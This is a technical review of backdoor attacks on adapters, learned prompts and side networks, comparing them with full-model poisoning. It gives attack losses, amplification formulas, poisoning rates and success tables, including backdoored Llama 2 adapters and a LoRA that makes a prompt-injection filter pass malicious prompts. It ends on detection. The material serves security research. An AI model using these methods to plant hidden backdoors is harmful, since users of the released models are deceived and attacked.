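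The 2024 experiments, which used Llama 2 7B as the base model, tested what happens when a user merges a backdoored adapter with a clean one for a different task. One backdoor inserted a company's name into answers, and the other was the negative-sentiment backdoor.

| Backdoored adapter | Clean adapter added | Answers with the company's name, before and after | Positive-sentiment score, before and after |
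|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Programming | 92.5%, 80% | 32, 45 |
| Programming | Mathematics | 85%, 55% | 30, 60 |

When both adapters were clean, the company's name never appeared and the sentiment score was 78. So both backdoors weakened but still worked, and the one in the programming adapter weakened more. Some of the weakening may come from the merging method, because Liu and colleagues added the thin matrices separately, which introduced the two extra terms. The merged adapters still scored higher than the base model on both mathematics and programming, so a user checking either skill would see an improvement.

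Even merging in an adapter trained for safety may do little to weaken the backdoor. When Liu and colleagues did this with LoRATK adapters in 2025, giving the safety adapter 40% of the total weight, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for medical adapters and only to 98.5% for programming adapters.

Changing the base model had a larger effect in some cases. Liu and colleagues attached their Llama 2 adapters to Llama 2 Chat, which has further training in conversation and safety. The company's name appeared in 60% of answers with the mathematics adapter, down from 92.5%, and in 15% with the programming adapter, down from 85%. Llama 2 Chat also scored slightly lower with the programming adapter than without it, so a user would have little reason to keep that adapter.

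Merging many models dilutes a backdoor further, because people often average the weight changes. In the made-up classifier, the backdoor works only if both adapters run at more than 75% of full strength, so an average that gives each of them a quarter of the weight would switch it off. *LoBAM* (2024) reports that earlier attacks on model merging became ineffective when the attacker trained with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. Its solution is to train a malicious and a benign model, both with LoRA, and amplify the difference between them:

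θ_released = θ_benign + λ(θ_malicious − θ_benign)

Each θ stands for all of a model's weights. The difference in brackets is mostly what the backdoor added, so a λ above 1 strengthens the backdoor more than the useful task. If the released model is then merged with a coefficient of 1/4, a λ of 4 restores the backdoor's contribution to its original size.

LoBAM has since become a standard test for defences. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) uses it with a λ of 4, along with BadMerging, an attack that changes all the weights and trains the backdoor to work over a wide range of merging strengths. In these tests, the attacker wants the merged classifier to give triggered inputs a chosen label. Amplification may lower the released model's accuracy if someone uses it without merging it, since the backdoor's contribution is then four times its original size. In the LoRATK experiments, doubling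 the backdoor's strength reduced task accuracy by 20 points.

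## Can a learned prompt carry a backdoor?

A learned prompt can be much smaller than an adapter. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Last One Standing*, used prompts of ten trained vectors for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Each vector has 1,600 numbers, so the whole prompt has 16,000, or about 0.001% of the model. Prompts of this kind can still link a trigger to a target output while the base model stays clean. (An attack called BadBone does the reverse, with a poisoned base model and a clean prompt.)

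### How a fixed prompt can respond to a trigger

Most learned prompts are the same for every input, so it isn't obvious how one could act only on triggered inputs. It can do so through attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token, the frozen weights compute three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Each token collects a weighted average of the other tokens' values, with more weight on those whose keys match its query. The prompt's vectors have keys and values too. For a token with query q, adding a prompt changes the result from o to

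(1 − w) o + w u, where w = P / (P + X)

Here o is what the token collects from the input alone, and u is what it collects from the prompt. X is the sum of exp(q·k) over the keys k of the input tokens, and P is the same sum over the prompt's keys. (Real models also divide q·k by a constant.)

The prompt is fixed, but its share, w, depends on the query. Suppose X is 20 and the prompt has one vector. If q·k is −2, the prompt's share is 0.7%, and the token collects almost the same information as it would without the prompt. If the trigger changes the query so that q·k is 5, the share rises to 88%. Because of the exponential, a moderate change in q·k nearly switches the prompt's influence on or off. Training can't change the matrices that compute the queries, but it can find prompt vectors whose keys match the queries that the trigger produces and whose values favour the target output.

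In the first layer, the prompt adds its own contribution to the input tokens' vectors but leaves the tokens' attention weights relative to one another unchanged. From the second layer on, this addition changes the tokens' queries and keys, and therefore how they attend to one another. In a vision transformer, the prompt vectors can also collect information from the image and pass it on. A prompt at the front of a left-to-right language model's input can't do this, because its vectors can't attend to the text that comes after them.

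A backdoor in a learned prompt works only if the frozen model already responds differently to inputs that contain the trigger. An attacker who can choose the trigger therefore has an easier task than one who must use a given phrase or patch, and the main attacks on image models train the trigger along with the prompt.

### BadCLIP: a prompt that depends on the image

*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is an early attack of this kind on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog":

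p(class i | x) = exp(sim(f(x), g(V, cᵢ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), g(V, cⱼ)) / τ)

In this formula, f turns the image x into a feature vector, and g does the same for a description made of the class name cᵢ and the surrounding words V. The function sim measures how similar the two vectors are, and τ is a constant. The prompt-learning method CoOp replaces V with trained vectors. Another method, CoCoOp, trains a small network h that computes the vectors from the image's features, so each image gets its own prompt.

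BadCLIP uses a network like CoCoOp's. The trigger is faint noise across the whole image that changes each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The attacker trains h and the noise δ together to minimise the average of

−log p(t | x + δ) − log p(y | x)

The first term pushes predictions on triggered images toward the target label t, and the second pushes predictions on clean images toward the correct label y. Bai and colleagues got better results when they trained the noise alone for a few rounds before training the noise and the prompt together.

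The trigger changes the image's features and, because h receives those features, it also changes the description of every class. Bai and colleagues fed clean and triggered versions separately to the image and text sides of the model and found the highest similarity to the target when both sides received the triggered version. The text side seems to matter more. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, found that the features of clean and triggered images largely overlapped, while the prompt vectors for triggered images formed a tight cluster. *SABRE-FL* (2025), which extends the attack to prompts that several parties train together without pooling their data, also describes the trigger moving the image's features towards the target and changing the prompt vectors.

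Bai and colleagues tested the attack on 11 datasets. They trained on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and tested on both halves. The table shows averages.

| Classes | Accuracy, hand-written prompt | Accuracy, CoOp | Accuracy, CoCoOp | Accuracy, BadCLIP | ASR, BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 69.3% | 82.7% | 80.5% | 79.6% | 99.5% |
| New | 74.2% | 63.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 99.0% |

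The ASR was above 99% in 17 of the 22 tests and never below 96.9%. CoCoOp is the fairest comparison for accuracy, since it uses the same kind of prompt without a backdoor. BadCLIP's accuracy was on average 0.9 points lower than CoCoOp's on the training classes and 1.8 points lower on new ones, though the difference on new classes varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 8 points on new aircraft models but fell from 97.7% to 84.0% on new breeds in a set of pet photographs, which would have given anyone who tested the pet classifier on new breeds a reason to reject it.

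A fixed prompt didn't transfer to new classes in the same way. When Bai and colleagues trained one with its own noise trigger, the ASR was 95.3% on the training classes but only 2.2% on new ones. This is probably because the class descriptions no longer change with the trigger, so the noise alone has to make the image's features match the target class better than any other class. Noise that can do this for one list of classes may fail for another.

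With the image-dependent prompt, the backdoor also transferred between datasets. After training on ImageNet, the ASR was 100% on nine of ten other datasets and 99.8% on the tenth. But the target was a class from the training data, so the test had to include it among the possible answers. If a user's label list omits the target, the noise can't make the model choose it.

Bai and colleagues' main results include no baseline ASR, which is needed because carefully chosen noise can also fool an ordinary classifier. Jindal and colleagues found some evidence that the backdoor is in the prompt generator. A slight change to the image barely changed the text features in a clean model but changed them substantially in a backdoored one.

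Jindal and colleagues also rebuilt BadCLIP in 2026 and adapted three older image attacks to prompt learning by altering 10% of the training images. The mean ASR across the four attacks ranged from 79% on ImageNet to 98% on a flower dataset for training classes, and from 70% to 98% for new classes. These averages are lower than BadCLIP's figures, but they don't show that BadCLIP itself did worse. The standard deviation on ImageNet was 39 points, which would fit three attacks with an ASR near 98% and one near 20%. The results do suggest that prompt backdoors are less dependable when the attacker uses a method designed for something else.

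### A token that switches the backdoor on

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, split a vision transformer's prompt into two parts. Fifty vectors, P, perform the useful task, and one more, the switch token S, turns the backdoor on. The first layer normally receives the image's patches and P. When the attacker attaches S, it receives S as well. The trigger is again learned noise, δ, limited to small changes. The attack, called SWARM, combines three losses:

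clean loss = ℓ(P, x, y) + ℓ(P, x + δ, y)

backdoor loss = ℓ(P, S, x, y) + ℓ(P, S, x + δ, t)

consistency loss = ‖F(P, x) − F(P, S, x)‖

Here ℓ is the classification loss for a given prompt, image and label, and F gives the features just before the final classifier. The clean loss trains P and the noise so that the model classifies images correctly without the switch token, even when they are triggered. The backdoor loss trains S and the noise, with P fixed, so that the model gives correct answers on clean images and the target label on triggered ones. The consistency loss trains only S, so that it leaves the features of clean images unchanged.

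Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 17 image tasks, with these average results.

| Prompt | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no attack | 61.5% | not tested |
| SWARM without the switch token | 61.5% | 60.8% correct |
| SWARM with the switch token | 60.0% | 97.9% get the target label |

The attack success rate was above 95% on every task. With the token attached, the accuracy loss averaged 1.5 points and reached 4.8 on one task. Without the token, the trigger usually had little effect, although on a set of driving scenes it cut accuracy from 69.2% to 62.6%.

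The losses conflict. When Yang and colleagues removed the switch token but kept both aims, one prompt had to give triggered images both the correct label and the target label. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the prompt's accuracy was only 36.6% and its attack success rate (ASR) was 66.4%. Without the consistency loss, the backdoor still worked, but accuracy with the token attached fell from 76.4% to 69.8%.

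Yang and colleagues also tried four older attacks, training only the prompt. Their average ASR ranged from 58.7% to 96.3%, and they reduced average accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Unlike SWARM, these attacks don't adjust the trigger to suit the frozen model and the prompt, so it seems hard to fit a small prompt to both the task and an arbitrary trigger.

SWARM requires the attacker to be a cloud provider with unusual access, one that trains the client's prompt, runs the model and can attach or remove the token at any moment. A provider with that much control could also change the model's answers directly, without a backdoor. The experiment is more convincing as evidence of how small a backdoor can be, since one token in the standard vision transformer tested is a vector of 768 numbers.

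### Generated prompts inside the model

The most recent of these attacks doesn't need the attacker to run the model. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a publisher who releases a prompt generator as a plug-in that improves accuracy. The generator, called VIPER, is a small network that reads the image's features at the third, sixth and ninth layers of a vision transformer and adds eight vectors at each. Like BadCLIP, the attack learns the trigger noise and the prompts together.

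On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the plug-in provided the advertised benefit, raising accuracy from 86.2% to 91.4%, and had an ASR of 100%. Liu and colleagues compared the plug-in on six datasets with a fixed prompt that they backdoored in the same way.

| Prompt | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 82.8% | 70.4%, 90.9% | 99.9% |
| Generated from the image | 87.8% | 75.2%, 94.4% | 99.9% |

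The ASR shows that a fixed prompt can carry a backdoor as reliably as a generated one when the classes stay the same. Liu and colleagues attribute the fixed prompt's lower accuracy to a conflict between the useful task and the backdoor. The comparison can't establish this because it includes no clean prompt of either type. VIPER has 2.3 million trained weights, far more than a fixed prompt of eight vectors, so it might have been more accurate even if neither prompt had a backdoor.

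VIPER also did better than SWARM in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but they probably copied the SWARM scores from Yang and colleagues, since the scores match to the second decimal place on three of the six datasets. VIPER's scores come from a different training setup, with 16 images per class.

### Learned prompts in language models

The image attacks use noise across the whole image as a trigger. Text has no direct counterpart to this, so attacks on language models have to use words. Cheng and colleagues describe two attacks that use nested rounds of optimisation to build into the prompt a shortcut from a trigger to a target label. A third chooses a different trigger for each input, but they say it works only if the prompt has enough vectors.

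*Last One Standing* tests a weaker attacker, a data supplier who can only alter training examples. Wen and colleagues compared three ways to adapt a language model to a classification task. Two train an added module, which is a learned prompt of ten vectors (a soft prompt) in one and a LoRA adapter of rank 16 in the other. The third, in-context learning, trains nothing and puts four solved examples in the model's input. The models were GPT-2 (124 million weights), GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and LLaMA (7 billion).

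The attack put a rare word at the start of some training examples and relabeled them with the target label. Wen and colleagues ran it on encyclopedia articles in 14 classes, news articles in 4 classes and questions in 6 classes. They left out a fourth dataset, film reviews with two labels, because in preliminary tests the backdoor badly reduced accuracy on it with all three methods.

For soft prompts and LoRA, Wen and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1 to 0.75. The ASR rose with the rate, and accuracy on clean inputs fell slightly. For in-context learning, they altered one, two or three of the four examples, and the ASR stayed close to random guessing. Whether the altered example came first or last made little difference. The paper presents these results as graphs without exact values.

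Like Abad and colleagues, they include inputs that already belong to the target class when they calculate ASR. If the classes were equally common, a perfect clean model would therefore have an ASR of about 7% on the encyclopedia articles, 25% on the news and 17% on the questions. An ASR close to these chance levels means the in-context attack had almost no effect.

The poisoning rates are far above those in recent adapter studies. Lelle got an ASR of 100% by altering 4.4% of the training examples, and Liang and colleagues altered only 2%. Part of the gap comes from the size of the training sets. Wen and colleagues trained on 200 news items, so a rate of 0.1 means about 20 altered examples, close to the 25 in Lelle's main experiment. *Last One Standing* doesn't test rates as low as a few percent, so it doesn't cover a data supplier who controls only that share of a large dataset.

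The results also don't provide a fair comparison between soft prompts and LoRA. To make the methods about equally accurate, Wen and colleagues used 800 encyclopedia articles for the soft prompt and 300 for LoRA, so the same poisoning rate gave the soft prompt more than twice as many altered examples.

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats this experiment on current language models. Lelle's larger model learned its backdoor from fewer altered examples. The same might hold for learned prompts, but Lelle used adapters, which change the computation in every layer. The recent evidence for learned prompts comes from image classifiers, mostly with triggers that the attacker trained to suit the model.

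## How do these attacks compare with poisoning the training of a whole model?

Full-model poisoning is the older way to plant a backdoor. The standard example is BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker stamps a trigger on some of the training images and relabels them. Training minimises the losses on clean and triggered examples, as it does for a backdoored adapter, but it can change every weight in the model. The ordinary task and the backdoor end up in the same weights, so nobody can detach the backdoor from the task.

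TrojanAttack, another early attack, starts from a finished model. The attacker picks a neuron near the output, searches for a pattern of coloured pixels that activates it strongly, and trains the model further on images stamped with that pattern. This takes less data, because the model already responds to the trigger. In the original form of the attack, the attacker also generates the training images and so doesn't need the developer's data.

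### BadNets and TrojanAttack against TrojanNet

Tang and colleagues ran BadNets and TrojanAttack on the classifiers they used for TrojanNet, their side network. Each cell below gives the ASR, then the accuracy loss in percentage points. BadNets and TrojanAttack each had one target label, while TrojanNet had a trigger for every label.

| Task | BadNets | TrojanAttack | TrojanNet |
|---|---|---|---|
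| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4%; 0.3 | 100%; 0.16 | 100%; 0.0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2%; 0.6 | 99.7%; 0.4 | 100%; 0.0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 98.4%; 3.4 | 99.5%; 1.4 | 100%; 0.1 |

With one target, all three attacks nearly always work, but they differ most clearly in how much they reduce accuracy on PubFig. If that test set has the 650 images listed in the paper's appendix, BadNets caused the model to classify about 22 fewer images correctly, TrojanAttack about nine fewer and TrojanNet about one fewer.

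The gap widens when the attacker wants several targets. Tang and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack with up to eight targets, each with its own trigger.

| Target labels | BadNets ASR, GTSRB | Accuracy loss, GTSRB | BadNets ASR, PubFig | Accuracy loss, PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 0.3 | 98.4% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.5 | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 1.0 | 76.2% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 52.3% | 2.4 | 57.1% | 5.9 |

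At every step, TrojanNet had an attack success rate of 100% and lost no accuracy. Tang and colleagues suggest that the amount of altered data BadNets needs hurts its performance. For one target, they added altered images equal to 20% of the training set. At that rate, eight targets would require 1.6 altered images for every clean one. A side network avoids this problem because each trigger has its own output neuron and the base model never trains on altered images.

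TrojanNet was also faster. Planting one backdoor with BadNets or TrojanAttack took about 10% of the original training time, which ranged from hours to days depending on the model. Tang and colleagues didn't run these older attacks on ImageNet because it would have taken too long. Training TrojanNet's side network took under an hour, and attaching it to a model took seconds.

BadNets requires only the ability to alter training data, so even a data supplier could use it, whereas TrojanNet requires a distributor's access to the model. BadNets also leaves the model's architecture unchanged.

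Tang and colleagues also ran the older attacks, but their settings may not have been the best ones for BadNets. Their 20% poisoning rate comes to about 7,000 traffic signs or 2,800 PubFig faces for a single target. Abad and colleagues altered only 0.5% to 2% of the images in their tests and still got an ASR as high as 99% with BadNets. The accuracy loss was below one point in nearly every setting. The main exception was ResNet-152 on a dataset with 200 classes, where the loss grew from 1.1 points at the lowest poisoning rate to 2.1 at the highest. They had frozen most of the weights in three of their four models, which may have limited the accuracy loss.

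Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, altered 5–20% of the training data for several image classifiers. Accuracy fell by at most one point in all but one test, where it dropped from 81% to 74%. The 3.4-point drop on PubFig therefore seems specific to one setup rather than typical of full-model poisoning. Neither study tested several targets at once, so their results can't confirm the fall to 52.3%.

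### Why frozen layers can block a backdoor

TrojanNet works even though the whole base model is frozen, but Abad and colleagues found that freezing layers can defeat a backdoor. They trained the last layer of four pretrained image classifiers on altered data. In VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, they also trained the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the values that pass through the network, and these three models could learn the backdoor. In AlexNet, an older design, they trained only the last layer, and the ASR was nearly 0%.

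Abad and colleagues then unfroze AlexNet's layers step by step, starting from the output. The attack success rate rose sharply once all three layers of its classifier were trainable, though the backdoor still worked less well on AlexNet than on the other models. They conclude that an attack is easier when a model trains from scratch or has many trainable layers. The claim about training from scratch is an extrapolation, because all their models started from pretrained weights.

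The two results are compatible if a trained part can learn a backdoor only when information about the trigger reaches it. Suppose a frozen network turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and a trainable last layer computes a score for each label from them. Adding the trigger changes the features by

d = φ(T(x)) − φ(x)

and changes the target label's lead over the correct label by v·d, where v is the difference between the two labels' weights. If the frozen layers ignore the trigger, d is zero and no choice of v can make the backdoor work.

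The attack is nearly as hard when the trigger changes the frozen features only slightly (a small d) as when it doesn't change them at all. Suppose the correct label's score is 3 higher than the target label's, and the trigger raises one feature by 0.1. To change the prediction, the last layer needs a weight above 30 on that feature. But if the feature also varies by 0.1 between ordinary images, that weight will shift their scores by 3 too, and training on clean examples will reduce it.

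A side network receives the trigger's pixels directly, so it doesn't rely on the frozen model to preserve the trigger's signal. LoRA usually changes early layers as well as late ones, so it can strengthen the signal before later layers discard it. A learned prompt depends more on how the frozen model already responds to the trigger.

Several results fit this explanation. AlexNet's last layer has about 41,000 weights for a task with ten classes, more than four times as many as TrojanNet's side network uses for 1,000 classes, so a shortage of trained weights can't fully explain its failure. The size of the trigger also mattered. With AlexNet's early layers frozen and its classifier section trainable, the ASR on handwritten digits was about 10%, no better than chance, when the trigger was 4% or 6% of the image's width. At 8%, the ASR was as high as 80% in some settings. Abad and colleagues also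 show that the frozen layers' output changes visibly with the size of the trigger.

Hong and colleagues saw a similar effect in a face classifier for which they trained only the last layer. The pretrained part ignored triggers in the corners of photographs, where its training images had no recognisable faces. When they used a watermark pattern instead, data poisoning had an attack success rate of 97%.

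Batch normalisation layers may explain why the other three classifiers learned the backdoor when AlexNet didn't. They gave those classifiers trainable weights throughout the network, somewhat like an adapter, and AlexNet has no such layers. Abad and colleagues propose other reasons, including the models' capacity and the position of AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random values during training, but say they aren't certain. Unfreezing AlexNet's classifier section also added tens of millions of trainable weights, so that experiment alone can't separate the effect of access to the trigger from that of capacity.

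Freezing the last layer has the opposite effect, because it forces the backdoor into the layers before it. In a *BackWeak* (2025) experiment, this made the backdoor pass more reliably to a second model trained to imitate the first one's features, raising the second model's attack success rate from 93.67% to 98.67%.

### Training all the weights or only a LoRA

If LoRA can strengthen the trigger's signal in many layers, it should be able to learn a backdoor about as well as full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights of a pretrained model. Two studies compared them on the same data and got different results.

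*Breaking PEFT Limitations* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoor attacks worked much less well when training LoRA modules than when training the whole model. The study attacked OPT, an open language model, on film reviews, product reviews and news articles. In its main tests, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label and doesn't change any labels. These examples are harder to spot because their labels are correct.

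Hong and Wang found almost no difference between the two kinds of attack in *Fewer is More* (2023). They used RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model, on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles. They altered 25% of the training data and changed the labels.

The table gives averages over each study's three datasets.

| Study and trigger | Labels | ASR, all weights | ASR, LoRA | Clean accuracy, all weights | Clean accuracy, LoRA |
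|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, rare characters | unchanged | 99.3% | 40.2% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, a sentence | unchanged | 98.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 92.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, sentence structure | unchanged | 97.8% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, wording of the prompt | unchanged | 93.9% | 44.6% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, further test | changed | 99.5% | 76.1% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
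| Hong and Wang, a sentence | changed | 100% | 100% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Hong and Wang, writing style | changed | 99.2% | 95.8% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Hong and Wang, sentence structure | changed | 99.9% | 99.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

Clean, fully fine-tuned models averaged 91.0% accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 90.0% in Hong and Wang's, so poisoning the full model reduced accuracy by at most about one point in either study. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, LoRA was more accurate than full fine-tuning with or without a backdoor, so its higher scores don't mean that the backdoor improved the model.

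On the film reviews, with rare characters as the trigger, full fine-tuning approached an attack success rate of 100% once there were more than 250 altered examples, while LoRA reached only 54.57% with 1,500. Lelle's LoRA, however, learned its backdoor from 25 altered examples.

Zhao and colleagues argue that training tends to discard information that doesn't help to predict the label, and that LoRA discards the trigger too because it has few weights to change. Leaving the labels unchanged should make the trigger even harder to learn. If a review containing the trigger is positive and labeled "positive", the adapter can predict the label from the wording alone, so training on it does little to teach the trigger. By contrast, when Lelle changed the label of a malicious prompt to "benign", only the trigger could account for the new label.

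But LoRA was also behind in the test where Zhao and colleagues changed the labels, so unchanged labels can't account for the whole gap. The studies also differ in their base models, triggers and share of altered data. Hong and Wang's LoRA trained only 0.5% of the weights, so training few weights doesn't rule out a strong backdoor.

Better evidence on this point comes from the attack that Zhao and colleagues propose. They first plant the backdoor in a small language model, BERT, by training all its weights. They then train a LoRA on a large model with the loss

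α·(error on the labels) + β·(difference in output scores) + γ·(difference in final internal vectors)

The two differences are between the small model and the large one, so the LoRA learns to imitate the small model, which already has the backdoor. With rare characters as the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews rose from 35.9% to 94.4%, averaged over four large models, and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.2%. On mathematics problems, the ASR rose from 61.4% to 99.4%.

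The same kind of adapter could therefore hold the backdoor all along, but ordinary training on the altered data had not produced it. Both imitation terms were needed in the test on OPT, where the ASR was 94.9% with both, 72.3% with only the output scores and 14.1% with only the internal vectors. The method did lower average accuracy by 3.6 points on product reviews with sentence structure as the trigger, although Zhao and colleagues describe accuracy as unaffected. It also requires control of the training loss, so a publisher can use it but a data supplier can't.

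Hong and Wang's results for other modules show that the type of module can matter more than its size. They gave each module the same share of trainable weights. Bottleneck adapters did about as well as LoRA, with an ASR of at least 94.7% in every test. Prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors for every layer, had an ASR of only 70–96% with the sentence trigger. Its accuracy was 65–84% across all the tests, far below the other methods, so it had trouble learning the ordinary task as well as the backdoor.

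### Editing the weights by hand

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training anything. *Handcrafted Backdoors* (Hong et al.) directly edits the weights of an already trained image classifier without changing its architecture. Like TrojanNet, the attack builds a path from the trigger to the target label, but it uses neurons that the model already has.

The attacker looks for neurons that can be removed without reducing the model's accuracy, and chooses those that respond most differently to clean and triggered images. They then increase or reverse the weights leading into these neurons until the two sets of responses hardly overlap. Finally, they strengthen the connections from these neurons to the target label. In the early layers of an image model, the attacker can also replace a filter, a small grid of weights that responds to a pattern, with one that matches the trigger.

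These handcrafted backdoors had an ASR of at least 96% in every successful attack. Hong and colleagues report an accuracy loss of under 3 points, but their rounded figures include two losses of 3 points, one of them from 97% to 94% on handwritten digits. The attack needed 50 to 250 images and took from a few minutes to an hour. On CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 100% with 50 images, while data poisoning needed at least 1,000 altered images to do comparably well.

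The attacker can also protect the backdoor from later training. During training, a connection's weight changes in proportion to the value that passes through it. Hong and colleagues adjust each chosen neuron so that its value is close to zero on clean images, so training on those images leaves its outgoing weights almost unchanged. After five more rounds of training on clean data, the ASR fell by at most about 11 points, compared with 16 for poisoned models. With a checkerboard trigger on CIFAR-10, it fell from 97% to 88% for the handcrafted backdoor and from 98% to 82% for the poisoned one.

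### A poisoned base model with clean modules

A user can also train a clean module on a base model that already contains a backdoor. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, studied this with image classifiers and models for medical signals such as heart recordings. The user copies the first layers of a public model, freezes them and trains the rest. If the attacker has altered the frozen layers so that a triggered input has the same features as an input from the target class, then

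φ(T(x)) = φ(x_target)

and the later layers must give both inputs the same label, whatever the user trains them to do. A frozen layer that erases the trigger protects every module above it, and one that turns the trigger into the target defeats them all.

Hong and Wang's own attack, PETA, adapts this idea to language models. The attacker doesn't know the exact module that a user will train, so PETA simulates one. If θ stands for the base model's weights and m for the module's, the attacker solves

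minimise over θ: L_attack(θ, m*(θ)), where m*(θ) minimises L_clean(θ, m)

In the inner problem, the attacker trains the module on clean data, as the user would. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts the base model so that the backdoor works with the resulting module and answers to ordinary inputs stay correct. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the module after every change to the base model, so the attacker updates the two in turn. The attacker then discards the module and releases only the base model.

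Hong and Wang trained new modules on these models with clean data. With LoRA, the ASR was between 92% and 100% in eight of nine tests, and 33% in the ninth, which used writing style as the trigger in news articles. Accuracy was at most 2.8 points below that of a clean model with all weights trained. Hong and Wang assume that the attacker knows the user's task and type of module. The attack also worked when a base model prepared for LoRA was used with bottleneck adapters, but the ASR was only 25% when one prepared for prefix tuning was used with LoRA.

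Ordinary full-model poisoning can also survive a user's clean module. In four tests where the user's data came from a different source than the attacker's, a base model poisoned with BadNets had ASRs of 99%, 90%, 43% and 76% after the user trained a LoRA. PETA had ASRs of 20%, 100%, 100% and 100%. Hong and Wang attribute the 20% to the much longer reviews in that test. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024) cites earlier research that found that training a small module removes a base model's backdoor less well than training all the weights.

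Deleting the module doesn't remove this kind of backdoor. When Hong and Wang removed the LoRA or bottleneck adapter from their film-review classifiers and kept only the final prediction layer, the ASR was 99–100%. It was only 46–83% when they removed prefix vectors, so those backdoors relied partly on the user's clean module.

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) deliberately create this reliance. Their attack targets image models that users adapt with a visual prompt, a border of trained pixels around each image. The attack alternates between simulating the user's prompt and training the base model. The base model's loss has three terms, which reward the target label on triggered images and correct answers on both the user's task and the original task. The design is meant to keep the backdoor inactive unless both a prompt and the trigger are present, so testing the base model alone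 should not activate it.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 model with this backdoor had an ASR of 98.66%, which Yang and colleagues report is 86.22 percentage points higher than that of a simpler baseline attack. The attacker needs data similar to the user's and some of the original training data, but does not control the user's prompt. Deleting the prompt should deactivate the backdoor, but the backdoor remains in the base model's weights, and the next prompt someone trains for that task could reactivate it.

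### The attacks side by side

The figures below come from different models and tasks, so small differences between columns mean little. The BadNets column uses Tang and colleagues' tests, except for the survival figure, which comes from Hong and colleagues. The LoRA column uses Lelle's filter for prompt injections, with survival figures from Li and colleagues. The learned prompt figures are for BadCLIP, and the PETA figures are for users who train a LoRA.

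| | BadNets | Handcrafted edits | TrojanNet | LoRA adapter | Learned prompt | PETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training data | Finished model's weights | Computation graph | Adapter's training data | Prompt training and trigger design | Base model's weights, before the user adapts it |
| Data | Altered images equal to 20% of the training set | 50–250 images | Artificial triggers and random image patches | 546 clean and 25 altered examples | 16 images per class | Data for the user's task or a similar one |
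| Compute | About 10% of original training time per target | Minutes to an hour | Under an hour to train, seconds to attach | One adapter training run | One prompt training run | Training of the whole base model |
| ASR | 97–98% | 96–100% | 100% | 100% in one run | 97–100% | 20–100% |
| Accuracy loss, points | 0.3–3.4 | Up to 3 | 0–0.1 (up to 0.8 in Guo and colleagues' test) | 0 in one run, about 1 at other ranks | 0.9–1.8 on average | Up to 2.8 |
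| Targets | 1; ASR of 52–57% with 8 | 1 | Up to 1,283 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After further training | ASR fell by up to 16 points | ASR fell by up to 11 points | Should survive, since clean inputs barely train it | From 56% to 6% in one model, from 82% to 88% in another | Gone if the user trains a new prompt | Usually survives the training of a clean module |
| If the user deletes the module | No module to delete | No module to delete | Clean base model | Clean base model, unless already merged | Clean base model | Backdoor remains, ASR of 99–100% |

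## Can a user detect or remove such a backdoor?

A user who distrusts an added module can remove it, which isn't possible when a backdoor shares its weights with the rest of the model. Removing the module restores the base model, but this only helps if the base model is clean. The user also loses any useful abilities the module added. Most users will therefore want evidence of a backdoor before they give up a module, or a way to disable the backdoor and keep the rest of the module.

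### Finding a side network

In TrojanNet, the base model already does the whole task, so the user loses nothing by deleting the side network. The user can find it by comparing the model's computation graph with the architecture that the developer published. The extra path and merge layer would both show up as differences. The user doesn't need to know the trigger, and the comparison works no matter how few weights the side network has.

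An unexpected branch doesn't prove a backdoor, because conversion and compression tools also change graphs. But the user can remove the branch and measure accuracy again. If accuracy doesn't fall, there is no reason to keep the branch. A fall is harder to interpret, because an attacker can also give a branch a useful purpose, as Guo and colleagues did with EDT.

Adapters normally add paths to a model's computation graph, so a user can't tell from the graph whether an adapter has a backdoor. Merging the adapter into the base weights removes those paths. Lelle treats merged adapters as a case where a user may be unable to inspect the weight change. But a user who has the exact base model can subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover the change, apart from rounding errors.

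### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. For each label t, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to clean images:

minimise over m and p: Σ L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|

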